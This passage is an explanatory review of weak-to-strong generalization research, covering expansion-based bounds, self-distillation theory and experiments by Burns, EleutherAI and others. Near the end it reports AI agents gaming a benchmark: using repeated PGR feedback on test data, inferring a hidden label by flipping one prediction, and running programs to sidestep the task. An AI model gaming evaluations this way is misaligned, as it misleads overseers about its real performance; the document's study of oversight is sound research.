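The student also no longer has to give the same answer on all of an input's neighbours. It is η-robust at an input if its answer changes on at most a share η of the neighbours, weighted by how common they are. A student whose answer changes on one in a thousand neighbours fails the old condition but is η-robust for any η of 0.1% or more. If the answer changes on an average share γ of neighbours, the student fails to be η-robust on at most a share γ/η of inputs. With γ = 1% and η = 10%, that is at most 10% of inputs.

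In return, the data must satisfy a stronger condition called robust expansion, which requires the neighbourhood to stay large even without its most weakly connected members. Suppose a set of 1,000 reviews has 550 neighbours, all equally common. Fifty of them are neighbours of every review in the set, and each of the other 500 is a neighbour of only one. Those 500 account for less than 1% of the connections, so a student that is η-robust with η = 1% could treat all 500 differently from the set, and only the other 50 count. The robust neighbourhood is the smallest group of inputs that accounts for a share 1 − η of the connections, with each connection weighted by how common its two inputs are.

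### The bound for pseudolabel correction

A short count explains the bound. Consider one true class in a two-class problem. Let α be the teacher's error rate on the labelled inputs of that class, and let D be the share of them on which the student disagrees with the teacher. The student disagrees either because it makes a new mistake or because it corrects one of the teacher's. Its errors are the new mistakes plus the teacher's mistakes that it keeps. Therefore

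student error = D + α − 2 × corrections,

where corrections are also a share of the labelled inputs.

Expansion sets a minimum number of corrections. The inputs that the student gets right have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and a consistent student gives those neighbours the same, right answer. If it is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labelled inputs, it corrects at least a share ¾*c* of the teacher's errors. Lang and colleagues limit D so that this holds, and add a term for inputs where the student isn't robust:

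student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3*c*/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) × share of non-robust inputs.

The teacher's error must be below 1/2 in each class, rather than 1/3. The bound holds for any student that meets the conditions, however it was trained. In contrast, the training objective of Wei and colleagues contains the expansion factor, so a developer would have to know it in advance.

A tighter version of the bound uses the student's actual share of right answers instead of three quarters. If *c* is 1 and the student is fully robust, it becomes

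student error ≤ (D − α)/(1 − 2α).

This is the formula for random noise at rate α, solved for the true error rate. A fixed teacher's mistakes then do no more harm than random ones, even though the teacher repeats them every time. Blum and Mitchell's co-training, which uses two independent views, is an example.

In Lang and colleagues' summary, a student improves on its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making further errors. Suppose a student copies the teacher's mistake of calling the "incredible burden" review positive. If it treats paraphrases alike, it must also call the "horrible burden" version positive, which contradicts the teacher's correct label for that version.

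A bag-of-words classifier weighs only individual words, so it can copy the rule exactly and avoid this penalty. But it gives the two paraphrases different labels, so it isn't robust, and the bound doesn't guarantee that it will outperform its teacher. Whether a teacher's mistakes can be corrected therefore depends on the student as well as the data.

### Inputs that the teacher leaves unlabelled

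Wei and colleagues' theorem can cover unlabelled inputs only by counting them as teacher errors, so it applies only if the teacher labels more than two thirds of each class. The rule for film reviews labels about 6% of reviews, too few to meet this condition.

Lang and colleagues prove a separate bound for coverage expansion. Suppose the student is wrong on some unlabelled reviews whose neighbours have correct labels. A consistent student is wrong on these neighbours too, so it contradicts their labels. A consistent student that agrees well with the labels therefore can't be wrong on many unlabelled reviews.

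This argument becomes stronger if the unlabelled reviews that the student gets right also have enough wrongly labelled neighbours, because the student must then contradict those wrong labels too. These corrections account for part of its total disagreement with the teacher, so less of that disagreement can come from mistakes. The upper bound on the student's error on unlabelled inputs depends on the disagreement that corrections don't explain. Greater expansion lowers this bound, and inputs where the student isn't robust raise it.

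### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb, a collection of 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. They used SentenceBERT, a pretrained network, to turn each review into a list of numbers, and trained a linear classifier on those numbers with the rule's labels for roughly 1,500 reviews. They trained it five times on random subsets, and decided when to stop training by checking its agreement with the rule on held-out reviews, without using true labels.

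| True class | Measured *c* | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement with the teacher | Bound on the student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (label 0) | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive (label 1) | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

On negative reviews, the bound was below the teacher's error, and the student corrected many of the teacher's mistakes. On positive reviews, where measured expansion was lower, the bound did not guarantee an improvement, and the student did slightly worse than the teacher. The bounds in the table come from the tighter version of the theorem. The simpler version gives 9% for negative reviews and the same 37% for positive ones.

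This agreement is encouraging but limited. The calculated bounds leave out the term for non-robust inputs, so they would be true guarantees only for a perfectly robust student. An upper limit of 37% also doesn't rule out a gain. For the student's errors in the table, Lang and colleagues report the worst of the five runs. On average, the student was wrong on 30.9% of positive reviews and the rule on 32.9%, a small gain that could be due to chance, since the standard deviation across runs was 4.6 points. For negative reviews, the reported average error of 4.5% is higher than the reported worst case of 4%, so the two sets of figures don't quite match.

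The contrast between students is clearer. The bag-of-words classifier matched the rule's accuracy exactly on labelled reviews of both classes, and it classified every unlabelled review as negative. Its accuracy over all test reviews was 50.1%. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. Most of this success came from coverage expansion, because the rule leaves about 94% of the reviews unlabelled.

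On unlabelled reviews, the calculated bounds were 37% for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones, and the student's worst errors were 16% and 29%. The bound for negative reviews is sensitive to small changes because one of the two expansion measures used to calculate it was only 0.16. Lowering that measure to 0.15 would raise the bound by more than 10 percentage points.

### Estimating expansion from samples

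As with photographs, a sample of reviews will rarely contain two neighbours, even if the distribution as a whole expands. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbours:

1. Take a review that the rule mislabels, such as the one with "an incredible burden".
2. Have a paraphrasing model rewrite it without using "incredible" or "horrible". This gives an unlabelled neighbour.
3. Have GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rewrite a sentence of the result to include the word that leads to the right label.
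4. Discard the result and try again if a classifier trained on true labels finds that the sentiment has changed.

The estimate of *c* for a given student was the share of mislabelled reviews whose generated neighbour the student got right, divided by the share of ordinary, correctly labelled reviews it got right. If these shares were 76% and 95%, the estimate would be 0.8.

The theorem depends on the lowest such ratio over all students of the chosen kind. Checking every subset of a collection exactly is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for all large collections. Even thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets. Lang and colleagues considered only the sets that a student could produce, and proved that the error from using a sample then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample's size, as long as the student's model class isn't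 too complex. But finding the worst set within the sample is still intractable, so they took the lowest ratio among the sets from their five trained students.

This shortcut can overstate expansion, because some other student might produce a set that expands much less. Faulty paraphrases can also inflate the estimate, since the classifier that checks their sentiment is wrong on about a tenth of reviews. The estimate can also be too low, because the generator returns only one neighbour per review and may miss others in the set. The method measures plain expansion, but the argument for students that are only robust on average needs robust expansion. The estimate also depends on how accurate the trained students are on paraphrases, so it isn't independent of the success it is meant to explain.

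The same data can be used to check the theory of Wei and colleagues. A more general version of their theorem requires that the mistakes a student copies from its teacher have more correctly labelled neighbours than there are copied mistakes. For every ten copied mistakes, the measurements imply about 14 such neighbours among negative reviews but fewer than seven among positive ones. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the positive reviews, at least with paraphrases as neighbours.

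All of this evidence comes from one word rule and one collection of reviews. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) applies the ideas of pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion to language models, but a brief search found no measurements of expansion on language-model data from 2025 or 2026.

### When the teacher knows only part of the data

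Cai and colleagues use expansion for a related problem, in which the teacher learned from one kind of data and the student must work on another. The teacher might have been trained on photographs of poodles eating dog food, while the new photographs show Labradors eating meat. The theory treats both kinds as parts of one group within the class "dog", and requires sets within the group to expand across the boundary between them. The student trains on unlabelled photographs of both kinds, and must match the teacher's labels on the poodles and give neighbouring photographs the same label everywhere, which extends the label "dog" to the Labradors.

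The guarantee holds even if the teacher is wrong on every new photograph, as long as its most common answer in each group of the familiar data is right. The bound on the student's error rises in proportion to how much more common a group becomes. If motorcycles make up 50% of the familiar vehicles and 90% of the new ones, the bound is 1.8 times as high as it would be without the change.

This condition is weaker for the teacher but not for the student, which must still make the same prediction on every version of almost every input. In an experiment on photographs whose subtypes differed between training and testing, Cai and colleagues found that FixMatch had a lead of more than 8% over methods that try to make the network represent the two kinds of data similarly. The result supports consistency training but doesn't measure expansion.

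### Inputs with both easy and hard cues

Expansion requires links between inputs that the teacher labels well and inputs that it labels badly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) suggests that these links come from inputs that contain both an easy cue, which a weak teacher can use, and a hard cue, which only a strong student can use. Other inputs contain only one of the two. Suppose a weak teacher understands the word "horrible" but not what it means when a reviewer leaves the cinema early. It correctly labels a review that mentions both. From many such reviews, the student can learn that leaving early is a bad sign, and apply this to reviews without the word "horrible".

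Shin and colleagues adapted the bound of Lang and colleagues to this case. Their version requires the student's right answers on inputs with both cues to expand to the teacher's mistakes on inputs with only the hard cue. The bound keeps the same form: the student's disagreement with the teacher, plus the teacher's error, minus twice a guaranteed number of corrections.

Real data has no labels for the cues, so Shin and colleagues estimated which inputs contain both. They assumed that an input has only the hard cue if the weak teacher's confidence on it is low. They counted a remaining input as having both cues if its internal representation closely resembles that of a hard-only input.

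In their main experiment, a model with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) labelled examples from 19 text datasets for one with 8 billion (Llama3 8B). The researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of each model. For each dataset, they kept the training set the same size and varied the estimated share of inputs with both cues from 0% to 100%. The student generally became more accurate as this share rose. It could do worse than its teacher when the share was low, and on some datasets it came close to a student trained on true labels when the share was high. Of about 5,000 inputs, the method found some 3,850 with both cues in a collection of Amazon reviews, but only about 660 in a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases.

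Cleaner labels could explain part of this improvement. Raising the share of inputs with both cues removes inputs the teacher is unsure about, which probably have the least accurate labels. Shin and colleagues separated the two explanations better in an experiment with artificial data, where they controlled the cues directly. Adding examples with only the easy cue gave the student more accurate labels but didn't help it on hard-only inputs. Adding hard-only examples didn't help either, because their labels were too noisy. Adding examples with both cues did help, mostly on hard-only inputs, where the teacher could only guess.

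## Self-distillation: students with the same capacity as their teachers

In Shin and colleagues' main experiment, the student had 16 times as many parameters as its teacher. A model that trains on its own outputs has no such advantage. The closest case in theory is self-distillation, in which a student trains on the outputs of a teacher with the same architecture. The student usually starts from scratch rather than from the teacher's parameters. It often trains on the same inputs as the teacher, and it learns the teacher's probabilities for all the classes (soft labels) instead of only the top answer.

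Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, note that students with the same capacity as their teachers are often more accurate than those teachers on held-out data, although retraining adds no new information about the task. Because the teacher also produces the training data, a student that beats it has improved on both the earlier model and the source of its own training data.

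### Retraining as repeated shrinkage

Mobahi and colleagues explained the gain with a generalised form of ridge regression. Ordinary ridge regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and chooses the weights that minimise

average squared error on the labels + *c* × sum of squared weights.

The second term is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and *c* sets its strength. Such penalties are a form of regularization, which is any restriction that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

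The labels of a training set can be split into independent patterns, called directions. A direction is strong if small weights are enough to fit it, usually because many inputs share the pattern. If *d* measures this strength, ridge regression multiplies the part of the labels in that direction by

*d* / (*c* + *d*).

With *c* = 1, a direction of strength 19 keeps 95% of its value and a direction of strength 1 keeps 50%. A student trained on the teacher's outputs with the same penalty applies the same factors again, so it keeps about 90% of the original value in the strong direction and 25% in the weak one.

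Suppose the true answers have a value of 10 in the strong direction and 0 in the weak direction, and label noise adds 4 in the weak direction.

| Model | Strong direction (truth: 10) | Weak direction (truth: 0) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Teacher | 9.50 | 2 | 4.25 |
| First student | 9.03 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Second student | 8.57 | 0.50 | 2.28 |
| Third student | 8.15 | 0.25 | 3.50 |
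| Fourth student | 7.74 | 0.13 | 5.13 |

The first retraining removes more noise than signal. Little noise then remains, so further rounds mostly remove signal, and the fourth student is worse than the teacher. The gain also depends on which direction the noise is in. If the noise had added 4 to the strong direction instead, the first student would have kept 90% of that error. A systematic error recurs on many similar inputs, so it is probably in a strong direction, where retraining barely reduces it.

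Mobahi and colleagues analysed a version in which the penalty changes each round to keep the average squared error on the current targets equal to a fixed tolerance. As the targets shrink, the tolerance becomes easier to meet, so the penalty grows and the shrinkage speeds up. Eventually the targets are so small that a model that outputs zero everywhere meets the tolerance, and every later student also outputs zero. When they fitted 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the fitted curve at first improved, then became too flat, and collapsed to zero after four fits. With a tolerance of zero, self-distillation would have had no effect, because each student would reproduce its teacher's outputs on the training inputs.

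They also retrained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for many rounds. Accuracy on test photographs first rose and then fell, while accuracy on the original training labels declined. This fits the theory, although strictly it applies only to squared loss and, among networks, to very wide ones.

### Retraining compared with a larger penalty

In the example, a larger penalty for the teacher would not have made retraining unnecessary. The best single penalty, about *c* = 2.3, gives an error of 2.64, while the first student's error is 1.95. The student does better because applying a small penalty twice separates the two directions more sharply than applying a larger one once. A single fit would need *c* = 3 to bring the weak direction down to 1, and it would then reduce the strong direction to 8.64, compared with 9.03 for the student.

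Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, worked out when retraining has this advantage. They let the student train on a mixture of the teacher's output and the original label:

target = ξ × teacher's output + (1 − ξ) × original label.

With the best choice of ξ, retraining can beat the best single penalty if the true signal is largest in the strongest directions, as in the example. They also proved that for some data retraining can never beat the best single penalty.

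Raising ξ from 0 to 1 reduces the error due to label noise but increases the error due to lost signal. The noisier the labels, the higher the best value of ξ, which can exceed 1. At ξ = 1.5, if the label is 1 and the teacher's output is 0.6, the student is trained towards 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, which is further from the label than the teacher's output. In several experiments on photographs with 30% or 50% of the labels wrong, values above 1 worked better than values in the usual range from 0 to 1.

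### The range of label corruption in which retraining helps

For classification, Das and Sanghavi found a range of label error rates within which the student is perfect and the teacher is not. Their idealised model has two equally common classes. All inputs of one class resemble each other equally, and inputs of different classes have no features in common. They flipped the same share of labels in each class at random. The teacher is a logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) with a ridge penalty. The student has the same penalty and trains only on the teacher's probabilities.

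When few labels are wrong, the teacher is already right on every input, so the student has nothing to correct. When very many are wrong, both reproduce every wrong label. Between these extremes, the teacher is wrong on exactly the inputs with flipped labels, while the student is right on all of them. The limits of this middle range depend on the penalty and on how similar the inputs are. For one setting, the theorem guarantees this result when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong, and the actual range is somewhat wider.

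Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, give a formula that explains these limits. They extended the model to many classes and simplified the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Count the teacher as the first training, its student as the second, and so on. If all classes are equally similar to one another, the output for a training input after *t* trainings is

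*a*ᵗ × its own label + (*b*ᵗ − *a*ᵗ) × average label in its true class + (1 − *b*ᵗ) × equal probabilities.

The numbers *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the penalty and the similarities. Because *a* is smaller than *b*, the input's own label loses influence faster than the class average does. Retraining therefore works like a vote among similar inputs in which the input's own label gradually loses its extra weight.

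The table shows the probability that each model gives to the true class of an input whose label is wrong. The values come from the formula for two classes, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9. A model answers correctly if this probability is above 0.5.

| Labels wrong | Teacher | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 47% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

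When 20% of the labels are wrong, the class average is clear enough for the teacher to overrule a wrong label. At 40% the teacher still gives the wrong answer, but it is less certain than the label was, and this is enough for its student to cross 0.5. At 47% the class average is so close to an even split that one retraining isn't enough. In general, the model is right on every input if, in every class, the share of right labels exceeds the share of any particular wrong label by more than

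1 / ((*b*/*a*)ᵗ − 1).

With these values of *a* and *b*, when between 25% and about 44% of the labels are wrong, the first student is perfect and the teacher isn't. More rounds raise the upper limit towards 50% but make the outputs less distinct. With 40% of the labels wrong, the true class gets a probability of only 0.51 after 20 trainings, so in practice a small disturbance could change the answer.

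The vote works because the features group inputs by their true class. If huskies form their own group, retraining spreads that group's most common label, even if that label is "wolf".

Both theorems also treat the training set as the whole population, so they describe accuracy on inputs whose labels the teacher has already fitted. Das and Sanghavi's equations imply that even the teacher would classify a new input correctly at any error rate below 50%, because it has not fitted a wrong label for that input. The jump from, say, 60% accuracy to 100% therefore comes from correcting errors the teacher memorised, and does not measure how much better the student is on new inputs.

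The gains on new photographs are smaller. Jeong and Chung trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 on top of an unchanged pretrained network, with random errors in the labels. With 70% of the labels wrong, the teacher scored 51.2% and its first student 52.9%, and further rounds added nothing. With 85% wrong, the teacher scored 35.3% and the first student 38.3%. Another student reached 42.2% at that error rate by training on targets that gave a probability of one half to each of the teacher's two most likely classes. These targets include the right class even when the teacher ranks it second. Das and Sanghavi likewise found that retraining only on the teacher's outputs brought larger gains as more of the labels were wrong, and no gain when all of them were right.

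### Teachers that have already shrunk too much

A student can also train on new inputs that the teacher labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for ridge regression that such a student can compensate for an under-regularized teacher, one whose penalty was too small to keep out the noise. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, report that the same work also found that a student can't improve on an over-regularized teacher and may do worse. This is because the student's penalty can only remove more signal. In the shrinkage example, a teacher with the second student's values, 8.57 and 0.50, would already have lost too much.

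Dang and colleagues found that even a student that is worse than its teacher can be useful, because the difference between the two shows the direction in which retraining moves the answers. They combined the two models' predictions:

prediction = (1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × student.

Here ξ mixes the trained models' predictions instead of the student's training targets, and it can be negative. A negative ξ can reverse the shrinkage caused by training. Suppose the true answer is 10 and each round of training keeps 80% of the signal, so the teacher predicts 8 and the student predicts 6.4. With ξ = −1.25, the combined prediction is 2.25 × 8 − 1.25 × 6.4 = 10.

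In general, let *R* be the teacher's average squared error, *S* the student's, and *C* the average product of their two errors. The best weight is

ξ = (*R* − *C*) / (*R* + *S* − 2*C*).

Dang and colleagues proved that, for large problems, the best mixture beats the teacher for almost every choice of the two penalties. One exception occurs when the inputs vary equally in every direction and the teacher's penalty is ideal.

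But a developer can't find the best weight from unlabelled data. For the same inputs, teacher and student, the best weight is 0 if the true answers are the teacher's predictions plus random noise, and 1 if they are the student's predictions plus random noise. The unlabelled inputs and the teacher's outputs are the same either way, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two cases. A small set of true labels is enough, however, because the formula needs only three averages and neither model has to be retrained.

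The same argument applies to a developer choosing between the teacher and the student. The developer can use unlabelled data to see that retraining changed the answers, but not whether it removed noise or signal.

### Limits on training time and data

Stopping training early can also shrink weak directions, as a penalty does, because the model has by then learned the strong directions much better than the weak ones. According to PulseAugur's *Linear models exhibit weak-to-strong generalization, challenging prior theory*, Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* that gains are almost unavoidable in standard logistic regression under certain data distributions, even if the student has no more capacity than its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point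 out that this result relies on stopping training before convergence.

Zeinalpour and Najafi removed both the penalty and the early stopping. Their teacher is a linear model that fits its noisy training labels exactly. It then labels *m* new inputs, and a student with the same features fits these pseudolabels exactly. If *m* is at least the number of parameters, the pseudolabels determine every parameter and the student is an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer pseudolabels, many sets of parameters fit equally well, and training selects the set with the smallest values. The shortage of data then acts like a penalty, so the student reproduces only part of the teacher and tends to keep more of it in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

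The shortage helps only if it removes more of the teacher's error than of its signal. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, both shrink by the same proportion and the student can't gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore used inputs whose variance falls as 1/*i*^α, where *i* is the direction's index. They ran simulations with 400 parameters and a teacher trained on 200 examples. The table shows how many pseudolabels the student needed to outperform its teacher.

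| Decline in variance, α | Variance of the label noise | Student better than teacher with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 18 to 399 pseudolabels |
| 1.8 | 2 | 1 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 39 to 399 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 to 2, or 30 to 399 |

In the two low-noise cases, a student with very few pseudolabels misses too much of the signal. In the noisiest case with α = 2.2, the teacher is so poor in places that a student with one or two pseudolabels beats it by discarding most of what the teacher learned, while a student with 10 does worse than the teacher. In every case, a student with 400 pseudolabels becomes a copy of the teacher and loses any advantage.

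These gains also depend on the source of the teacher's errors. In a second model, Zeinalpour and Najafi removed the label noise and gave the teacher and the student separate sets of random features. The teacher's errors then came only from having too few features, and a student could outperform the teacher only if it had more features. Equal capacity was enough to correct for noise in the first model, but not to make up for what the teacher could not represent.

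Large language models show a similar loss of advantage when they train on a lot of teacher-labelled data. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that beyond some point, more of this data made students overfit to their teachers. The students' advantage then fell towards zero, even when they had much more capacity than their teachers. This is consistent with the upper limit in the linear model, but the cause may be different. Busbridge and colleagues measured the effect without deriving a threshold, and the linear model's threshold of one pseudolabel per parameter can't simply be applied to networks with billions of parameters.

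More labels from a fixed teacher therefore help the student copy the teacher's mistakes, whereas more labels with independent random errors would help it learn the correct labels. For the student to outperform its teacher, whatever limited the copying, such as a penalty, a short training run or a small dataset, has to stay in place.

### From linear models to fine-tuning

A linear model can approximate fine-tuning if the network's parameters stay close to their starting values, as *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* explains. The network's outputs then change almost in proportion to the changes in its parameters. Each parameter acts as a feature whose value for an input is the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. A strong direction is then a pattern of answers that the pretrained network can produce after a small adjustment.

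In this approximation, the outputs shrink towards those of the starting model instead of towards zero, so the student's starting point matters. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model to make the teacher, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the teacher's outputs. With a penalty or a short training run, the student keeps most of the strong changes that the first fine-tuning made and loses more of the weak ones. If the developer instead starts the student from the teacher's parameters and uses the teacher's exact probabilities as targets, training changes nothing unless the developer alters the inputs or the targets.

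In linear models, a student can provably outperform its teacher without greater capacity or new information about the task, but self-distillation can also make the model worse. These results can't predict which will happen to a particular language model, because that depends on whether its errors lie in strong or weak directions, which nobody can determine from unlabelled text.

Linear models also leave out changes to the features, which may matter more in practice. Moniri and Hassani analysed a nonlinear model in which the student learns easy features of the task from its teacher and gets harder ones from its own broader pretraining. This works only if the student's pretraining contains something that the teacher can't capture. The gains in linear models may therefore have a different cause from those in language models.

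## Weak-to-strong generalization in experiments

Burns and colleagues studied students that had learned more in pretraining than their teachers had, using weak models in place of human supervisors. They were concerned about training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of code, its users may not be able to judge whether the program is safe to run. By using weak models as supervisors on tasks with known answers, the researchers could measure how much poor supervision reduced the students' performance.

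### Models, tasks and results

The models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For the language and reward-modelling tasks, the researchers trained the teacher on half of the training data and had it label the other half. For the chess experiments, they used two separate sets of 50,000 puzzles in the same way.

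| Task | What the model predicts | Label from the weak teacher | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Whether a statement or answer is right, or a similar two-way choice | Its probability for each class | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Its most probable move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size |
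| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot responses a person preferred | Its probability for each response | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. Larger students closed more of the gap on these tasks but less of it in chess. The poor result on reward modelling matters most in practice, because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

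### The confidence loss

To keep the student from copying its teacher's errors, Burns and colleagues mixed the student's own answer into its training target:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's answer.

The student's answer counts as 1 if its probability is above a cut-off and as 0 otherwise. The training target is a weighted average of this value and the teacher's probability. The weight on the student's value, α, starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%, which is above the cut-off. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training slightly raises the student's probability.

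With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also helped little or did some harm on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. The method works only if the student's confident answers tend to be right, since otherwise it reinforces mistakes, as self-training does. It also requires a rough estimate of how common each class is, because the cut-off moves so that half of each batch counts as 1. That is practical with two classes but has no obvious equivalent for written answers.

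Different remedies worked on the other tasks. In chess, having each model teach a somewhat larger one, in a chain that ended with the largest, helped. In reward modelling, extra training on the text of the conversations, without ratings, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. Neither remedy worked everywhere, and many others failed. For instance, the researchers had the student rephrase its inputs and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. The expansion theory recommends this kind of consistency penalty, but it did not improve results on the few language datasets they tried.

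### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their teachers was often noticeably higher than the teachers' accuracy, so the students had copied some of the teachers' errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to copy them.

The student also copied the teacher more as training went on. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. It was learning the teacher's error patterns rather than memorising individual examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked improved PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15 over training to the end, and by 0.1 over stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked.

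Experiments with artificial errors show that how much a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on whether it can imitate the teacher's errors. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier on a language model's internal features, and each teacher was a similar classifier that used only some of those features. The student could therefore reproduce any teacher exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student became far more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that teacher had been without the added errors, having learned the teacher's systematic errors but not the random ones.

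The same held for fully fine-tuned models. The researchers created several sets of labels with equal error rates, including one with all the errors on the longest questions, and PGR varied widely between them. Students learned the long-question errors especially fast. In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question to tell the student the teacher's verdict and ask for its own, so the student could copy the teacher's. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and even with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

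### Prompting and the limits of the analogy

The researchers also tested the models with prompting alone. On seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. Prompting with five examples labelled by the weak teacher matched, and sometimes beat, plain weak-to-strong fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss was usually still better. In chess, some students that learned from much weaker teachers performed worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

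Burns and colleagues name two main ways in which their set-up may be too optimistic. The first is pretraining leakage. The strong models were probably pretrained on text much like the test questions, written by people who knew the answers, and such text may not exist for abilities beyond the human level. As a partial check, they tested image models pretrained on unlabelled photographs. With a teacher that had 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. Students can therefore outperform their teacher without having seen labelled answers in pretraining, although the photographs still showed the objects they had to recognise.

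The second is that human errors may be much easier for a language model to imitate than a small model's errors, because it is pretrained to predict what people write. The experiment with the verdict in the question suggests how harmful this could be, though human errors would rarely be that easy to copy.

### A replication, and models that teach their equals

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. On four of the 25 datasets, teacher and student were both nearly perfect, so there was no improvement to measure. The student outperformed its teacher on the other 21. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of those 21, but its average advantage was small and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.135). This is consistent with OpenAI's earlier experiments, in which the confidence loss also had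 little effect on models of this size.

EleutherAI also had a strong model teach an equally strong one. The trained student relabelled its own training set, and a fresh copy of Llama learned from the new labels. The researchers expected a gain because the new labels should be more accurate than the old ones, and because even a perfect copy of the first student would do no worse. Doing this twice didn't consistently improve performance. This is the replication's closest experiment to a model training on its own revisions. But the student gave each example a single direct answer, with no chance to criticise or revise it, so the result is only weak evidence about what a critique might add.

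Models can still gain from their own labels if they have not yet been fine-tuned for the task. *Trust Functions* includes three cases in which the same pretrained model was both teacher and student. One of its methods filters the labels with a small network that predicts from the teacher's internal activations whether each label is right. This network is trained on true labels, but for questions from other datasets.

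| Teacher and student | Test | Before training | Own labels | Own labels, filtered | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | Multiple-choice questions | 43.1% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Multiple-choice questions | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics | 18.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% | 28.4% |

Training on true labels helped only slightly more than training on the models' own labels, so most of the benefit in this table probably has little to do with information about the right answers. Training may have taught the models the format of the task or helped them use their existing knowledge more reliably. EleutherAI's first student had already learned the task, which could explain why later students did not improve further.

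These results don't show that the students outperformed their data. For Qwen3-0.6B, 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct, while the student reached only 61.6% accuracy.

### A search by AI agents

Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better training methods in parallel. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, the kind of problem on which OpenAI's students had done worst. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

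That figure is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the test data helped them choose their methods. They exploited this by training models from many random starting points, keeping the one with the best score and using it to train the next generation. They also changed their prediction on a single example and worked out its true label from whether PGR rose or fell. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they needed neither teacher nor student.

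As a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the methods to new tasks, judging solutions in mathematics and in programming, and adjusted only the methods' settings. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. The other worked in mathematics but failed on code because it relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much worse for code.

Two of the discovered methods show where the extra information came from. The first, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness:

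1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, with several wordings and with the responses in both orders. This gives an initial probability.
2. Estimate how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, depending for instance on how confident it is and on whether the strong model agrees.
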